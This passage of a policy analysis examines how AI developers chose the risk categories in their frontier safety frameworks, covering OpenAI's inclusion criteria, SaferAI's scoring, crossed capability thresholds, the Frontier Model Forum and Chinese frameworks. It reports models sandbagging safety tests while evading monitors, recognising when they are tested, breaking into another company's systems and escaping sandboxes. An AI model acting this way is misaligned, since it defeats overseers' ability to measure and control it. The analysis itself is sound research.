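*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, examines how California should carry out the law. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government checks what they say. California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These decisions may have effects well beyond the state because New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach.

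Some of the people involved have also changed jobs. Marta Ziosi had been one of the vice-chairs who drafted the European Code. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had joined the California office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group had joined OpenAI.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 would require a developer to report such a break-in only if someone died or was injured, if the harm reached catastrophic scale, or if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. These rules could leave officials without early evidence about one of the dangers the law names. The Carnegie report recommends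 that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The report also concludes that California will have to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may then improve extremely quickly. SB 53 provides no easy way to add this to the list. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature would have to revisit that definition itself.

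## Whether the list rests on analysis: stated reasons and what models later did

Developers who chose their risk categories by analysis should be able to explain both what they included and what they excluded. Few have done so. Google DeepMind described analyses of only the four domains it chose in 2024, and Anthropic's first policy excluded indirect harm by definition. OpenAI and Meta went further and published general criteria for including a risk, so their reasoning is the easiest to check.

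### The rules for inclusion

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk counts as measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests for abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

Meta's four conditions are nearly identical to OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI notes that its criteria drew partly on Meta's framework, so the two sets are better counted as one piece of analysis than as independent confirmation.

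OpenAI also published the criteria sixteen months after its first four categories, so they can't explain how biological weapons and cyberattacks got onto the list in 2023. OpenAI used the criteria to sort its existing list, and as a result it made AI self-improvement a separate category, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier, and removed persuasion from the framework.

### Four dangers put through the criteria

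OpenAI has not published a scorecard for each danger. The table applies OpenAI's wording to four of them, and only the bottom row records what the company decided.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Persuasion | Mass discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Doubtful, because of the physical barriers | Nobody has shown a path to severe harm | Yes, if many small losses count as one harm |
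| Measurable | Partly | Not fully, outside classified settings | Yes, for changes of opinion | Yes, for bias in a model's answers |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | Depends on what a swayed election costs | Depends on adding up small losses |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Yes, for small groups | Yes, because of the lower cost | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, if the disease spreads | Yes | Doubtful | Mostly no |
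| OpenAI's decision | Tracked | Research category | Outside the framework | Not listed |

Biological weapons meet the criteria, but only with some judgment. Governments made such weapons long before 2021, so the danger is new only because OpenAI specifies a novice as the attacker. The definition allows this because it counts a harm as new if people could not previously have caused it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An epidemic also takes weeks to spread, and vaccines and quarantine can limit it, but OpenAI argues that a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions and that society has few defences ready.

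Measurability takes the most judgement. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon: coming up with an idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. They mostly check whether the model can supply information or use relevant tools, such as ordering materials online. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could not settle whether a good score closely tracks the danger.

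Nuclear weapons could do at least as much harm, and much faster. OpenAI gives two kinds of reasons for demoting them. A builder needs fissile material, specialised equipment and expertise that is largely classified, so a chatbot's help is less likely to lead to a bomb. OpenAI also can't fully study the subject without access to classified information, which makes the danger hard to measure. It doesn't say which reason was decisive, so the lower tier may reflect a smaller risk or only the difficulty of measuring it. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse weapons questions, and it says it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model could meaningfully help. Amazon and Microsoft track all CBRN risks, including nuclear ones.

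Persuasion meets more of these criteria than its removal suggests. Propaganda is old, but under OpenAI's wording a harm can count as new because it has become cheaper to cause, and the company argued in 2023 that models make persuasion almost free. Researchers have measured persuasion in experiments with tens of thousands of people. It fails the severity criterion, for which OpenAI published no calculation, and probably the speed criterion.

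That still doesn't explain why persuasion is missing from the research categories, which is what Mowshowitz objected to most. A research category needs only the potential "to cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which is a research category, mentions successful social engineering, in which a model tricks people into helping with an attack. A model that persuades an employee to reveal a password is doing social engineering. So by OpenAI's own account, persuasion can contribute to a severe cyberattack, and it seems to meet the lower standard for a research category.

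Mass discrimination could meet OpenAI's standard of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose many employers and banks screen applicants with the same model, and the model marks down one ethnic group. If 20 million people each lost $10,000 in wages or credit over several years, the total would be $200 billion. OpenAI does not say whether losses spread across so many people count as one harm, whereas California's law requires a single incident. Discrimination would more likely fail on other grounds, because people and older software already discriminate widely, courts can order compensation, and companies can fix or replace a model. Even these grounds are debatable, since a firm that screens half the country's job applicants with one model is doing something nobody could do in 2021.

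The criteria clearly separate an engineered epidemic from minor harms such as a chatbot's rudeness. They are much less decisive for harms that build up from many small effects, because the result depends on which effects are counted together. OpenAI itself uses more than one definition of catastrophic risk. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which was written for regulators and covers harmful manipulation, OpenAI warns that its Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

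Researchers outside the companies often define frontier AI risk differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) opens with three examples: tools for generating deceptive or harmful content, offensive cyber capabilities, and biased outputs that worsen inequality. Only the cyber example is a standard tracked category. The other two are not obviously less serious, especially since they already affect people.

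A company may still test for dangers it leaves off the list. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported tests of how the model handles self-harm, violence, fraud and, for teenagers, eating disorders and emotional reliance. These tests have scores but no High or Critical thresholds, so a bad result doesn't oblige OpenAI to hold back a model the way a bad result in a tracked category can.

### How hard developers look for other dangers

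A careful analysis would include a search for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such a search in the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the most detailed scoring of them so far. Working at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks, they assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 resulting judgements, they gave a score, the passages it rested on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

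The criteria come from a model of risk management that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this model, a company should identify risks, analyse and evaluate them against a stated limit, treat them with safeguards, and have people inside and outside the company who can check its decisions.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score for combining every company's best practice |
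|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to focus on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offence, without a process for detecting new threats. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that each company repeatedly surveys the whole field and arrives at the same few dangers. A company can analyse biological weapons carefully and still have done little to look for other risks that belong on the list.

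All twelve also scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A company that hasn't said how much risk it would accept can't easily show that a danger missing from its list of categories is small enough to leave out.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to their scores. They assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. They also scored the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and some of the scoring was subjective. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped develop the model behind the criteria, so a low score partly measures distance from SaferAI's own recommendations. A median of 18% doesn't mean that the companies have done 18% of the work needed for safety. The finding on unknown risks is more reliable than the overall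 percentages because it doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted.

Some companies promise to keep looking for new risks. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically and when it learns something important. It says it draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies, the US government and "relevant legal and policy mandates". Google DeepMind says its assessments include "systematic risk identification". These commitments are better than nothing, but a promise to update a list is weaker than a method for finding what is missing. It is also hard to treat OpenAI's analysis as independent, because it draws partly on other companies and the law.

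### What Cohere left out

Cohere's framework departs most clearly from the usual list. It omits autonomous AI and nuclear weapons, and concentrates on risks to the businesses that buy Cohere's models.

Choosing risks this way makes sense if the aim is to protect customers, but a framework built around customers will tend to miss harms to everyone else. Most of the people a nuclear weapon or a runaway AI system would harm are not Cohere's customers, and the Seoul commitments cover severe risks in general.

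Cohere's focus on business customers is an especially poor reason to leave out autonomy, even if the company doubts that AI could take over. Businesses are the users most likely to give an AI agent access to their internal systems and let it work for long periods. In its current policy, Anthropic singles out situations where people rely heavily on a model with access to sensitive assets, because a misaligned model could do serious damage there.

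Its omission of nuclear weapons is easier to defend. OpenAI's description of the physical barriers supports it, and a company that sells business software is badly placed to study classified weapons work. But OpenAI kept studying the danger, which takes much less effort than setting a threshold.

A company whose models are well behind the best could also argue that its models can't do much in either area. That would be a fair reason today, but it would stop being one as the models improved, so the company should also promise to check again. Cohere's last place in the study doesn't show whether these arguments are sound, because companies score higher for making commitments and Cohere made few.

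### Whether the abilities arrived

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided that several models had reached, or might have reached, levels that called for stronger safeguards.

| Date | Developer and model | Category | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | It could not rule out that the model needed level 3 safeguards |
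| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Biological and chemical weapons | High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, an earlier model than Astra | Cybersecurity | It would treat the model as High |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High |

OpenAI has placed at least one released model at High or above in each of its three tracked categories. The evidence behind these decisions varies widely.

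#### Biology: a precaution that has lasted

Anthropic first used its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied them because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established this. OpenAI used the same reasoning for ChatGPT Agent two months later.

Two companies reached the same conclusion within two months, but this is limited evidence that the category was well chosen. Both relied heavily on tests of knowledge and planning, and neither showed a novice making a weapon. The models had become good enough at biology to worry the people who had predicted this in 2023, which gives the category some support, but whether a capable model would lead to a working weapon remains as uncertain as it was then.

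#### Cyber: working attacks

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and after more tests it concluded on September 1 that the model did meet it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used far fewer words to do it. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

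Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in the browser and built an attack that, when the browser opened a web page file, escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

These examples demonstrate the dangerous ability itself, which the biological tests don't, but they still don't quite cover the wording of the threshold. A Critical model can find and exploit flaws of every severity, with no human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The published examples involve a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts steered the work, and its plain-language summary says only that Astra can do this without a person "guiding each step". The gap between the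 evidence and the threshold is much smaller than in biology, though a sceptic could still argue that Astra fell slightly short. Waiting for the model to break into many more systems before classifying it as Critical would have been incautious.

#### AI research: a High rating

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rating of High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), quoting the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that it was the first model at that level OpenAI had released to the public. Its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach High. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting that Astra did "rather than dodging".

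The rating means that a model has reached the level OpenAI chose in 2025 as an early warning, about eighteen months before the company had to use it. It does not mean that AI research has escaped human control, which is the risk the category is meant to track.

#### How much foresight this shows

Cyber offence is the best prediction on the list. GPT-4 was poor at hacking, so including cyber offence in 2023 meant predicting that models would improve quickly, and by 2026 they had.

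However, the companies deserve only limited credit, because general-purpose models have become better at most things. If developers had listed a different set of skills in 2023, models would probably have crossed some of those thresholds too. Models also became more persuasive, yet OpenAI took persuasion off its list. A crossed threshold shows that the developer was right to expect the ability, but not that the ability is more dangerous than the ones it left out, and none of these ratings records a catastrophe.

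The frameworks also anticipated some failures inside a company. OpenAI's April 2025 framework warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxes or monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's ability to deal with every other risk. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Despite the warning, OpenAI had not taken full precautions. It said in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, and had not covered all training and use of models with tools.

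A developer can foresee a danger without being prepared for it. OpenAI defined Critical cyber ability well before Astra, but its 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards that a Critical model would need. OpenAI worked out many of them in the summer of 2026, when Astra was already in development. By September, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that its safeguards as a whole were good enough for release.

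### The rewrite that has not appeared

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching [the Critical] level with any model". Astra reached that level before any such update.

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but "evolve" could also mean a more modest revision.

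As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, but it has published material that might go into one. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", without saying whether it meant the Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and public release.

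Meanwhile, OpenAI's categories have stayed the same. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) assesses biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, as the 2025 framework requires. OpenAI's recent documents put much more emphasis on models that act against instructions during training and testing. OpenAI could make this concern a fourth tracked category, as Anthropic has in effect done, or treat it as a condition on all training. The second option would change how OpenAI works but not which categories it tracks.

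### Whether developers track what they can measure

A skeptic could argue that the list owes little to threat analysis, and that developers track the dangers they know how to test for and leave the rest to others. Considerable evidence supports this. Anthropic cited ease of testing in 2023, the European drafters considered it when they chose their risks, and OpenAI made it a formal condition in 2025. OpenAI puts nuclear weapons in its lower tier partly because it can't study them properly, even though they could do more damage than almost anything on the list.

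The framework contains OpenAI's reply. A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Without a test, the company would have to stop work on a hunch or ignore the threshold, and outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its promise. Dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure may still become research categories, for which it promises to improve the threat models and develop tests. Autonomous replication is a research category for that reason.

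This arrangement is reasonable as long as the research produces results. OpenAI set no deadline for the research, and more than a year and a half later, none of the five research categories from April 2025 has become a tracked category.

The companies' choices also fit the objection less well than one might expect. OpenAI dropped persuasion, even though it is easier to measure than biological weapons because researchers can ethically run the experiment on thousands of volunteers. Most frameworks leave out bias in a model's answers, which is easy to test. All three of the early developers track AI R&D automation, although it is very hard to measure, as Anthropic's repeated rewriting of its threshold shows. Measurability seems to decide some borderline cases, such as nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, but the rest depend more on how a company defines severe harm, which experiments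 can't settle.

Even the dangers that can now be measured may become harder to measure reliably. One of OpenAI's research categories is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it could. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It also did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests, and Mowshowitz wondered whether it was holding back, though he had no direct evidence.

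Developers seldom track this kind of awareness as a separate category. If it grows, it could make the tests for every category they did choose unreliable. OpenAI plans to find a test that a model can't game or, if that fails, to assume the highest score the model might plausibly have achieved. A company that often had to assume the highest score would be assigning ratings largely on suspicion, much as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for biological weapons.

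## Imitation, shared advisers and the expectation of law

Developers' published reasons explain only part of the list, since most have never said why they left other dangers out. The rest of the agreement may come from contact between companies, their advisers and governments. Sociologists have studied such contact in other fields for decades, and their work suggests what evidence to look for.

### Why organisations in one field grow alike

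The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same line of work become so similar. In *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, they say that the state and the professions had replaced market competition, which weeds out inefficient forms, as the main cause. They argue that once a group of organisations becomes a recognisable field, people who try to change their own organisation tend to make it more like the others, even when each of them acts rationally.

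*We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices*, an online note on the article, quotes the three pressures that the article says make organisations alike. "Coercive" pressure comes from political influence and the need to look legitimate. "Mimetic" pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy a standard response. "Normative" pressure comes from professionals, who share training and contacts and carry the same ideas into each place they work.

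Coercive pressure corresponds to anticipating regulation, although it also covers a company that merely wants to look responsible. The other two pressures correspond to the two forms of imitation, which are copying a rival and taking the list of risks from the same advisers. Independent analysis has no counterpart in the theory, which is about similarity that arises even when organisations aren't solving the same problem separately.

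DiMaggio and Powell expected the pressures to depend partly on unclear goals and uncertain technology. Both are common in frontier AI. Developers disagree about how much harm counts as severe, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

Each explanation should leave somewhat different traces:

| Explanation | Dates | Wording | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
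| Independent analysis | A developer adds a category after new evidence about models | Phrases and thresholds differ | The developer's own threat research |
| Copying rivals | A developer adds a category after a rival does | Distinctive phrases or arbitrary numbers recur | Rivals' frameworks |
| Shared advisers | Several developers add a category at about the same time | The structure is the same but the words differ | Research groups and outside experts |
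| Regulatory anticipation | A developer adds a category after an official signal, a draft or a law | Legal terms appear | Laws and codes |

These traces are only clues, because private conversations leave none and a company preparing for an expected law acts before the law exists. Beckert (2010) argues that the same three pressures can also make organisations less alike, so two companies with different lists may both have been under outside influence.

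### What the developers cite

Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework says that a "broader conversation" about such documents informed it. Its first footnote links to the British government's 2023 catalogue of safety practices, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which the 2024 edition had also cited. The 2026 footnote adds the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Anthropic's page on complying with the California law SB 53. DeepMind was therefore looking at both a rival's work and that rival's preparations for regulation, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

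The footnote is good evidence about the general method, but DeepMind does not relate any of these links to a particular danger. It attributes its choice of risk domains to "early research", and says it looks for risks using internal lists, its own experts and relevant outside work. So DeepMind credits others with helping to shape its framework but presents the categories largely as its own conclusion.

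Some of DeepMind's vocabulary also appears in EU rules. DeepMind says it addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", the expression the EU's AI Act uses to define systemic risk. It also calls the documents "Safety and Security Frameworks", the name of the document that the European code of practice requires. These phrases suggest that people with the law in mind edited the text, though they don't show that the law determined DeepMind's categories.

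DeepMind may have borrowed another phrase from the Code through METR. An August 2025 edition of METR's template for developers (METR, 2025) used the same three verbs as the Code and DeepMind: "direct", "modify" and "shut down". It was published after the final Code and before DeepMind's September revision. METR had released the template into the public domain in English, French and Chinese. Developers can copy it without giving credit, so a missing citation is weak evidence that a company didn't use it.

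Other developers' influences are clearer. OpenAI acknowledged drawing on its peers' frameworks, including Meta's criteria for choosing risks, and xAI cites the European Code. Naver's use of a sixfold increase to trigger new tests closely resembles DeepMind's, as does Microsoft's top level for automated research.

However, the frameworks do not look like copies of a single document. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with international risk management standards and found a similar overall structure and a set of predefined risks, but different terms and procedures. It also found that companies often left the reasons for their thresholds implicit. This is roughly what one would expect if developers had learned a method from the same people and then filled in the details themselves.

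The comparison also shows ideas moving from companies into standards. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards include criteria for deciding which risks are in scope, "such as plausibility, severity, measurability, and immediacy". OpenAI had published criteria with nearly the same names six months earlier, and its framework was one of the five they examined. If a standards body accepts the recommendation, developers may later cite the standard as outside support for criteria that one of them devised.

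### The Frontier Model Forum and its consensus

In June 2025 the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them had safety frameworks. That year the Forum described what those frameworks had in common, and its reports give the clearest view of how competitors discuss these risks with one another.

#### Biological thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (May 12, 2025) found "slight variations on the same core" threshold for biology in all six frameworks. A model reaches that threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum based the brief on discussions among its members and with biosafety experts and government representatives.

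An appendix sets the companies' wording side by side. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a critical level for a model that helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". OpenAI used this idea in December 2023, more than a year before Microsoft's framework appeared, so Microsoft probably took it from OpenAI. The Forum's summary most resembles Anthropic's threshold, which refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. None of the other five companies uses all three verbs.

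The appendix also makes the companies look more alike than they are. The Forum included only thresholds on which there was "key consensus" and left out several of Meta's scenarios. The differences that remain are substantial:

- Anthropic assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year to work.
- DeepMind looked for a large increase in a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.
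- Amazon required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon.
- Meta asked whether small groups could carry out complex laboratory work.

The Forum reported that companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help for low-skilled attackers. They did not yet share a definition of how much help was "significant". The Forum also warned that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory.

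The companies had also begun to agree on how to test. The Forum lists five abilities that may indicate a model has reached the threshold. Four closely match stages that OpenAI's tests cover, and the fifth is carrying out biological research autonomously. Once companies share a set of tests, each new developer has a practical reason to adopt the category those tests measure.

#### Three domains of agreement

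The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, published on June 18, 2025, says that "consensus is emerging" on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last combines models that pursue their own goals with models that automate AI research.

This was a loose consensus. The Forum reported that every member's framework covered "two or more" of the domains, and a company could meet that description without tracking autonomous behaviour. Meta's framework at the time covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

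The Forum also describes four features of a risk that belongs in a framework. These closely match the conditions that OpenAI and Meta use, except that OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable. But the Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale damage, while OpenAI requires hundreds of billions.

The Forum's report contains another reason for the choice of risks. It says that different countries generally acknowledge the risks in these frameworks, while culture may affect how people see other AI risks. Almost everyone opposes engineered epidemics and attacks on power grids, but people disagree much more about when political persuasion becomes manipulation or when a model's answer is biased. Companies that need a common list will find it easier to agree on the first group, even if the second does more harm.

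The three domains do not include persuasion. DeepMind added harmful manipulation three months later, departing from its own industry body's published consensus and moving closer to the European Code.

#### What the companies had not settled

The Forum found no agreement on the baseline for uplift. For its initial assessments, Anthropic compared its models with the resources available in 2023. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download, and Meta included other frontier models in its comparison.

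The Forum calls the danger of a moving baseline "risk creep", but also warns that a fixed one can leave a careful company with stricter rules than its competitors. The companies agreed on the danger their thresholds should address but chose different baselines, which affect how soon a threshold begins to cost them money. If they had simply copied each other's thresholds, they would probably have copied the baselines too.

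DeepMind's 2026 framework contains a related reason to want a common list. It argues that some safeguards do little good unless all the relevant companies adopt them, since an attacker can use a rival's unprotected model. A developer that has reached its own conclusions about a danger therefore still gains if its competitors track it too, so companies have a reason to coordinate even if they are not copying thoughtlessly or preparing for a law.

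The Forum's account still weakens the case that the developers arrived at the same categories independently. It describes threat modelling as a "distributed effort" by developers, outside researchers and specialists, who meet at workshops and run exercises together. Similar conclusions from six companies that consult the same experts don't count as six independent confirmations. But the two reports came out after all six frameworks, so the reports themselves can't have been the original source of the categories.

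### People who changed sides

Advisers can also spread ideas by changing jobs. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI before ARC. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, made Christiano its head of AI safety. Jade Leung, who helped organise the February 2023 workshop on dangerous capabilities while at OpenAI, later became chief technology officer of the British institute.

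The people who evaluate the frameworks overlap with those who write the rules. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair for the European Code, was the first author of the October 2025 comparison with international standards. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, which scores companies' frameworks, co-wrote it. The job moves after the Carnegie report on SB 53 fit the same pattern.

People who moved between companies, research groups and regulators could easily have carried ideas with them, but these careers don't show that any particular category spread this way. The moves also can't explain much of the original list, because several came after the first frameworks.

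Autonomous replication is the best test of how much influence the advisers had, because ARC's ideas about it had reached both Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul ministers' statement. Yet by December 2025 only Magic still listed it among its main threats, which suggests that the advisers were good at getting an idea considered but did not control the list. Companies dropped replication from their main lists when they came to doubt the threat model or preferred to track automated research.

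### Which categories came before the law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published categories for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy more than a year before the EU finished its Code. The governor of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the reference list in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). The companies can't have adopted their main categories to comply with rules that didn't exist yet.

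Later additions look different:

| Developer | Addition | Date | Rules that already covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for harmful manipulation | September 22, 2025 | European Code |
| Anthropic | Tiers for cyber offence, in its compliance framework | Shortly before January 2026 | European Code and SB 53 |
| Meta | Loss of control | 2026 | European Code and SB 53 |
| xAI | Harmful manipulation | June 30, 2026 | European Code |
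| OpenAI | Harmful manipulation, in its compliance framework | 2026 | European Code |

The evidence is strongest for xAI, which cites the Code, and for OpenAI and Anthropic, which put these additions in documents written for regulators. It is weaker for DeepMind, because Flynn and colleagues credited the change to research that had begun by 2024. But the European drafts had named manipulation well before DeepMind acted, so both the research and the rules could have influenced the decision.

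Meta's case is also ambiguous. Adding loss of control brought its list of risks close to California's, but Meta added it in a year when AI agents became much more capable, and after several rivals had covered the same risk.

Comparing dates is a better way to detect compliance with a law than anticipation of one, because a company that expects a law will act beforehand. Developers already knew from the White House commitments of July 2023 which dangers concerned the American government. Cases in which company decisions differed from official signals are more useful evidence.

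The expectation of regulation explains very little of why companies track AI R&D automation, for example. OpenAI and DeepMind set thresholds for it before any government had asked them to, and companies kept tracking it after the European drafters stopped listing it separately.

Conversely, governments on both sides of the Atlantic named discrimination as a risk early, but most developers never put it in their frameworks. If developers had chosen their categories by guessing what governments would require, they would probably have included it.

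OpenAI's decision on persuasion also contradicts the simple view that developers track whatever risks they expect the law to cover. OpenAI removed the category after successive European drafts had listed manipulation, and did not restore it to its own framework after the final Code was published. This fits Beckert's point about divergence, since DeepMind and OpenAI responded to the same legal pressure with different kinds of document.

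### A comparison with China

Chinese developers answer mainly to different regulators, so they should have less reason to adopt the list if Western regulation produced it. If the dangers are obvious to anyone who studies the technology, Chinese researchers should identify them without Western help.

#### Seven areas in Shanghai

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested 18 Chinese and Western models in seven areas:

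- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI R&D
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory had written the underlying framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable danger, much like the alert thresholds and critical levels of Western companies. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry.

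*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported updated tests in February 2026. The tests covered five of the framework's seven risk areas, leaving out collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry. The paper's overview of the framework still lists all seven, so only the testing was narrowed.

The Western influence is explicit in both reports, which cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when they introduce the idea of frontier risks. Liu and colleagues use DeepMind's wording when they write that models may assist in the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of cyberattacks, and they cite Google in the same passage. The 2025 report also used Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute.

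The laboratory's list differs from the current Western one, though. Six of its seven areas, including deception and self-replication, appear in some form among the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. Most Western companies no longer track those two separately. The seventh area, collusion, concerns groups of AI agents that work together to commit fraud, and no Western developer in METR's comparison has it as a main category.

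The 2025 report also gives one familiar label an unfamiliar meaning. It uses "uncontrolled AI R&D" for a model that appears to follow its developers' goals during development but secretly pursues others, which Western companies would call misalignment. Anyone comparing only the headings would wrongly count this as a shared category.

#### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform's second version launched on July 19, 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

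The four domains are close to the Frontier Model Forum's consensus, perhaps partly because of which tests were available. Concordia's first report relied on existing benchmarks such as CyberSecEval 2, which Meta built. An organisation that wants to compare many models cheaply will use existing tests, and most of those measure dangers that Western researchers chose earlier. Categories can spread this way without anyone deliberately copying a framework.

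Concordia has also brought the two research communities together. Its newsletter's account of a 2026 forum in Shanghai features both Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the European Code, and Zhou Bowen, one of Liu's co-authors. DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure can operate across borders when professionals attend the same meetings.

#### The official framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the country's internet regulator guided the work and research institutes, specialist bodies and companies took part.

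TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) groups risks by source. "Inherent" risks come from models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. "Application" risks come from how people use AI, and "derivative" risks are effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. An earlier version had only the first two classes, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows in a comparison with the European Code.

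This much broader scheme includes several dangers that Western developers track. TC260 warns that AI makes cyberattacks easier, and that agents pursuing a legitimate task may attack other systems without being told to. It is also concerned that recursively self-improving AI could develop faster than people can predict or control.

The same document covers false answers, bias, leaks of personal data and injuries caused by robots. It also includes the risk that other countries will cut off China's supply of chips and software, which Western developers would be unlikely to put in a safety framework. A standards committee serves a government with many concerns, so it has no reason to cover only sudden catastrophes.

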